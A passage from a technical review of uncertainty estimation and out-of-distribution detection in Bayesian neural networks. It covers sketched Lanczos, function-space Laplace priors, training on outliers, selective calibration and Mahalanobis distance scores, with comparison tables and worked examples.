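The Lanczos algorithm approximates the most important of these directions by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the GGN. But storing 100 of them for a network with 200 million weights takes 20 billion numbers. *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* (Miani, Beretta and Hauberg, 2024) compresses each vector as soon as the algorithm produces it, using a random transformation, called a sketch, that approximately preserves lengths and angles. Compressing each vector to a million numbers would cut total storage to about 300 million. The sketching error grows with the number of directions and classes and shrinks as the sketch gets larger.

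The table compares this score with others that had the same memory limit, equal to three copies of the network's weights.

| Training data | OOD data | Sketched Lanczos | Low-rank linearised Laplace | Diagonal linearised Laplace | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
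| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

The sketched score is the best or joint best in three of the four rows, but it ranks clothes as more familiar than digits for a network trained on digits. The CIFAR-10 results are poor for every method. The ensemble's AUROC of 0.46 is hard to reconcile with the 0.950 David measured on the same two datasets. The network here had only about 200,000 weights, and the detection score may have been different.

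In a larger test, a network with 200 million weights was trained on ImageNet without some of the classes, which served as OOD data. The sketched score beat low-rank linearised Laplace on seven of eight left-out classes, with AUROCs between 0.37 and 0.83. These results come from a single trained network.

Compressing the posterior makes its variance practical to compute for large networks, but the variance is not always a good score for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. It also does not calibrate the predicted probabilities, which need temperature scaling or another correction.

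### Putting the prior on functions

A Gaussian prior on weights affects predictions away from the data only indirectly. *FSP-Laplace* (Cinquin and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a Gaussian process as the prior on the network's outputs. The user chooses a mean function, usually zero, and a kernel that expresses how smooth or periodic the function should be. To work with a finite network, the method compares its outputs with this prior at a set of context inputs $C$, which need no labels. In simplified form, training minimises

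$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(f_C - m_C)^\top K_C^{-1} (f_C - m_C),$$

where $f_C$ holds the network's outputs at the context inputs, $m_C$ the prior means and $K_C$ the prior covariances. A Laplace approximation around the result then has the precision matrix

$$G + J_C^\top K_C^{-1} J_C,$$

with $J_C$ the Jacobian at the context inputs. The second term replaces the $\delta I$ of ordinary Laplace.

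In the model with two weights, the training data constrain only the first weight, with a total curvature of 25. Suppose ordinary training gives an unfamiliar input with Jacobian $(0, 1)$ a logit of 6. With $\delta = 1$, linearised Laplace gives this logit a variance of 1 and the prediction a confidence of 0.994. If the input is used as a context input with prior mean 0 and prior variance 4, training moves its logit to 0, because the training data don't constrain the second weight. Its variance becomes 4 and its confidence 0.5, while the familiar input's variance stays at 0.04.

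The example improves detection without affecting the familiar input, and it changes the mean as well as the variance, which linearised Laplace cannot do.

The main objection is that someone must choose the context inputs. If an input's logit depends on a third weight that affects neither the training outputs nor the context outputs, it gets no such correction. With one or two input dimensions, a grid of context inputs can cover the region of interest. But a small colour photograph has 3,072 pixel values, so even a grid with two values for each would need $2^{3072}$ points.

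Context inputs near the training data make the network underconfident, because pulling their logits towards zero also pulls down the logits of similar training images. The kernel matters too, and one that works well in two dimensions may have no advantage on images, as D'Angelo and Henning's experiment with digits showed.

Function-space priors are most promising where people know a lot about the function, as in some scientific problems, and can cover the relevant inputs. Cinquin and colleagues report their clearest gains when prior knowledge is plentiful. For photographs, another collection of photographs is a natural choice of context inputs. The method then closely resembles training on outliers, and its success depends on how similar those images are to the ones it must later detect.

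### Training on outliers

In 2021, Kristiadi and colleagues tested four ways to include outliers in the training data of a BNN, using a shrunken version of ImageNet as the outliers:

- The "none class" method adds an extra class to the network and labels every outlier with it.
- Soft labels represent every label as a vector of probabilities, with equal probabilities for outliers.
- Mixed labels keep ordinary labels for familiar images and use soft labels only for outliers.
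- The fourth method includes each outlier once with every possible label, which rewards equal probabilities.

Adding a none class gave the best OOD detection overall. It also has the clearest Bayesian interpretation, because it only adds a class and more labelled data. Soft labels gave worse accuracy and calibration on CIFAR-100. The table shows the effect of the none class on several methods, with FPR95 averaged over six OOD test sets not used in training. Lower is better in every column.

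| Method | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-100 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal Laplace | 7.5% | 53.6% | 8.3% | 81.3% |
| Diagonal Laplace, none class | 6.6% | 20.1% | 6.1% | 47.4% |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 1.7% | 60.3% | 4.0% | 81.0% |
| Cyclical SGHMC, none class | 6.2% | 25.0% | 2.4% | 43.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 4.5% | 32.3% | 1.9% | 73.3% |
| Deep ensemble, none class | 4.8% | 17.0% | 1.7% | 44.4% |

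Detection improved greatly in every case. Calibration improved or stayed about the same in five of the six cases and got clearly worse for cyclical SGHMC on CIFAR-10. The ensemble with a none class did well on both measures on both datasets.

The ECE values may be unreliable. The MAP network was 94.8% accurate on CIFAR-10, so overconfidence could contribute at most 5.2 percentage points to its ECE, but the reported value is 10.0%. The rest would have to come from underconfidence, which is unusual for an ordinary network. The improvement in out-of-distribution detection is too large for these doubts to matter.

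Training takes about as much compute as doubling the batch size, and prediction takes almost no extra compute. Accuracy can fall slightly. For the Laplace approximation on CIFAR-10, it fell from 94.8% to 94.0%. One possible reason is that ImageNet contains dogs and trucks, which are also CIFAR-10 classes, so some images labelled as outliers belonged to familiar classes.

The larger problem is finding suitable outliers. Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear where to get them for specialised tasks such as medical analysis. They also tried artificial outliers, made by scrambling, blurring and changing the contrast of the training images. With these, Laplace with a none class had an FPR95 of 26.4% on CIFAR-10, still about half the value without outliers. On CIFAR-100 it was 64.5%, so the artificial outliers gave much less benefit than real photographs.

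The none class also worsens calibration on distorted images of known classes. These look somewhat like outliers, so the network assigns part of their probability to the none class. Kristiadi and colleagues suggest measuring calibration only on inputs with a low none-class probability. Another option is to divide the probabilities of the known classes by their sum. If the network gives 0.66 to "dog", 0.09 to "cat" and 0.25 to "none", the probability of "dog" among the known classes is 0.88. The user could then calibrate this value and use the 0.25 for detection.

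### When lowering confidence on outliers hurts calibration

Huang and colleagues found more of a conflict than Kristiadi and colleagues did. They trained BNNs on CIFAR-100 by minimising

$$\mathcal{F}(q) + \lambda\, \mathcal{E}(q) + \gamma\, \mathcal{C}(q).$$

The first term is the usual variational loss. The second penalises miscalibration on the training data by comparing confidence with correctness across pairs of examples that have similar confidence. The third, called confidence minimisation, is the average over the posterior of

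$$-\sum_{x \in \text{outliers}} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(k \mid x, w),$$

which is smallest when every class has the same probability.

The calibration penalty halved the BNN's ECE but did not help out-of-distribution detection. Confidence minimisation made detection almost perfect but could make the network underconfident on familiar images. Combining the penalties did not fully resolve this, because at the same level of detection, the calibration penalty improved ECE but reduced accuracy.

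The near-perfect detection overstates what to expect in practice, because Huang and colleagues took both the training outliers (6,000 images) and the test outliers (another 4,000) from Tiny ImageNet. They also measured detection by how much the distributions of confidence on familiar and unfamiliar images differ, ignoring which is higher. A network that was always more confident on unfamiliar images would get a perfect result on this measure but an AUROC of 0 from maximum softmax probability.

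The two experiments' results probably differ partly because they treat outliers differently. A "none" class lets the network mark an image as unfamiliar without making the known classes equally likely. Confidence minimisation has no separate output for this, so the same probabilities must express doubt about both which class an image belongs to and whether it belongs to any. The networks, penalties and training schedules also differed, so the experiments don't isolate this cause.

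### Rejecting inputs to restore calibration

To repair the damage on familiar images, Huang and colleagues added selective calibration. A small second network, the selector $g$, decides whether to accept each input. The aim is for confidence to match accuracy among the accepted inputs:

$$P\big(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = r,\; g(x) = 1\big) = r \quad \text{for every } r \in [0, 1].$$

This differs from rejecting every input with low confidence. A prediction with confidence 0.4 is acceptable if such predictions are right 40% of the time, but a prediction with confidence 0.9 is unacceptable if such predictions are right only 70% of the time.

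The selector receives the main network's confidence and four measures of how unusual the input's features are, including the distance to nearby training examples. It learns from 5,000 held-out images to reduce miscalibration among the inputs it accepts. After training, a threshold sets how many inputs it accepts.

With selection, the version with both penalties beat the version without the calibration penalty on accuracy, ECE and detection only when the selector accepted less than half of the familiar images. Its accuracy was 25% higher than a standard network's, its ECE was 20% lower and its detection measure was 50% higher, but it rejected about half of the familiar images. Part of the accuracy gain comes from rejecting harder images.

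Selective calibration therefore only partly resolves the conflict, because good results on the accepted images depend on rejecting the others. This can be worthwhile if a doctor or a larger model can handle the rejected cases. In his thesis, Huang develops the second option with a small model that answers when it is likely to agree with a larger one and otherwise passes the case to it. If rejecting images is impractical, an obvious alternative is to recalibrate the network after training on outliers. This could correct general underconfidence without rejecting any images, but it could not restore lost accuracy.

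### One score for prediction and another for detection

A network can report a calibrated probability $\hat{p}(x)$ and use a separate score $s(x)$ to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Recalibrating $\hat{p}$ then has no effect on the AUROC of $s$, and $s$ can be changed without affecting ECE. For a BNN, $\hat{p}$ could be the recalibrated average prediction and $s$ the mutual information. For an ordinary network, $s$ could be the distance from an input's features to those of the training data.

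The Mahalanobis detector is a widely used score of this kind. It computes the average feature vector $\mu_k$ of each class and a shared covariance matrix $S$ of the features around these averages. The score is the distance to the nearest class:

$$s(x) = \min_k\, \big(\phi(x) - \mu_k\big)^\top S^{-1} \big(\phi(x) - \mu_k\big).$$

The Mahalanobis score avoids last-layer Laplace's problem with OOD inputs whose features are small, because it measures distance from the training data instead of from zero. Suppose a network has one feature, whose values on familiar inputs have a mean of 10 and a variance of 1. An OOD input with a feature of 5 has only a quarter of the logit variance of a typical familiar input, but its Mahalanobis score is 25, compared with an average of 1 for familiar inputs.

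In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Izmailov and colleagues, the Mahalanobis detector beat HMC on both OOD datasets with a tiny fraction of the compute. A user who wants good detection on these datasets therefore does not have to accept poorly calibrated probabilities. The comparison also changed the detection score, so the result does not show that BNNs are useless for detection.

Distance scores also take little memory and compute. With ten classes and 512 features, the Mahalanobis detector stores about 267,000 numbers and needs one pass through the network per input. A detector based on the nearest training examples would store 25.6 million numbers for 50,000 images. A deep ensemble with five members needs five passes per prediction.

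These scores still depend on the features. If the network maps an aeroplane to the same features as a cat, neither a feature distance nor last-layer Laplace can tell them apart. Uncertainty about earlier layers might help, because weight samples could then give the aeroplane different features. Results also vary between OOD datasets, as Raina and Schmah found with a distance computed from the logits.

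A complete system must combine the detector's score $s(x)$ with the confidence $\hat{p}(x)$. The usual rule is to reject an input if $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold and otherwise to report $\hat{p}(x)$. This can make the network less well calibrated on the inputs it accepts, because the detector also rejects some familiar inputs. Suppose a network has confidence 0.8 on a group of familiar images, and is right 90% of the time on the easier half and 70% on the harder half. It is perfectly calibrated on the group as a whole. If the detector rejects the harder half, the network still has confidence 0.8 on the accepted images but is right 90% of the time.

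The remedy is to set the detection threshold first and then recalibrate on the held-out images that the detector accepts. Unlike selective calibration, this doesn't require rejecting half of the familiar inputs. The user still has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable, but doesn't have to weaken the detection score to improve the probabilities.
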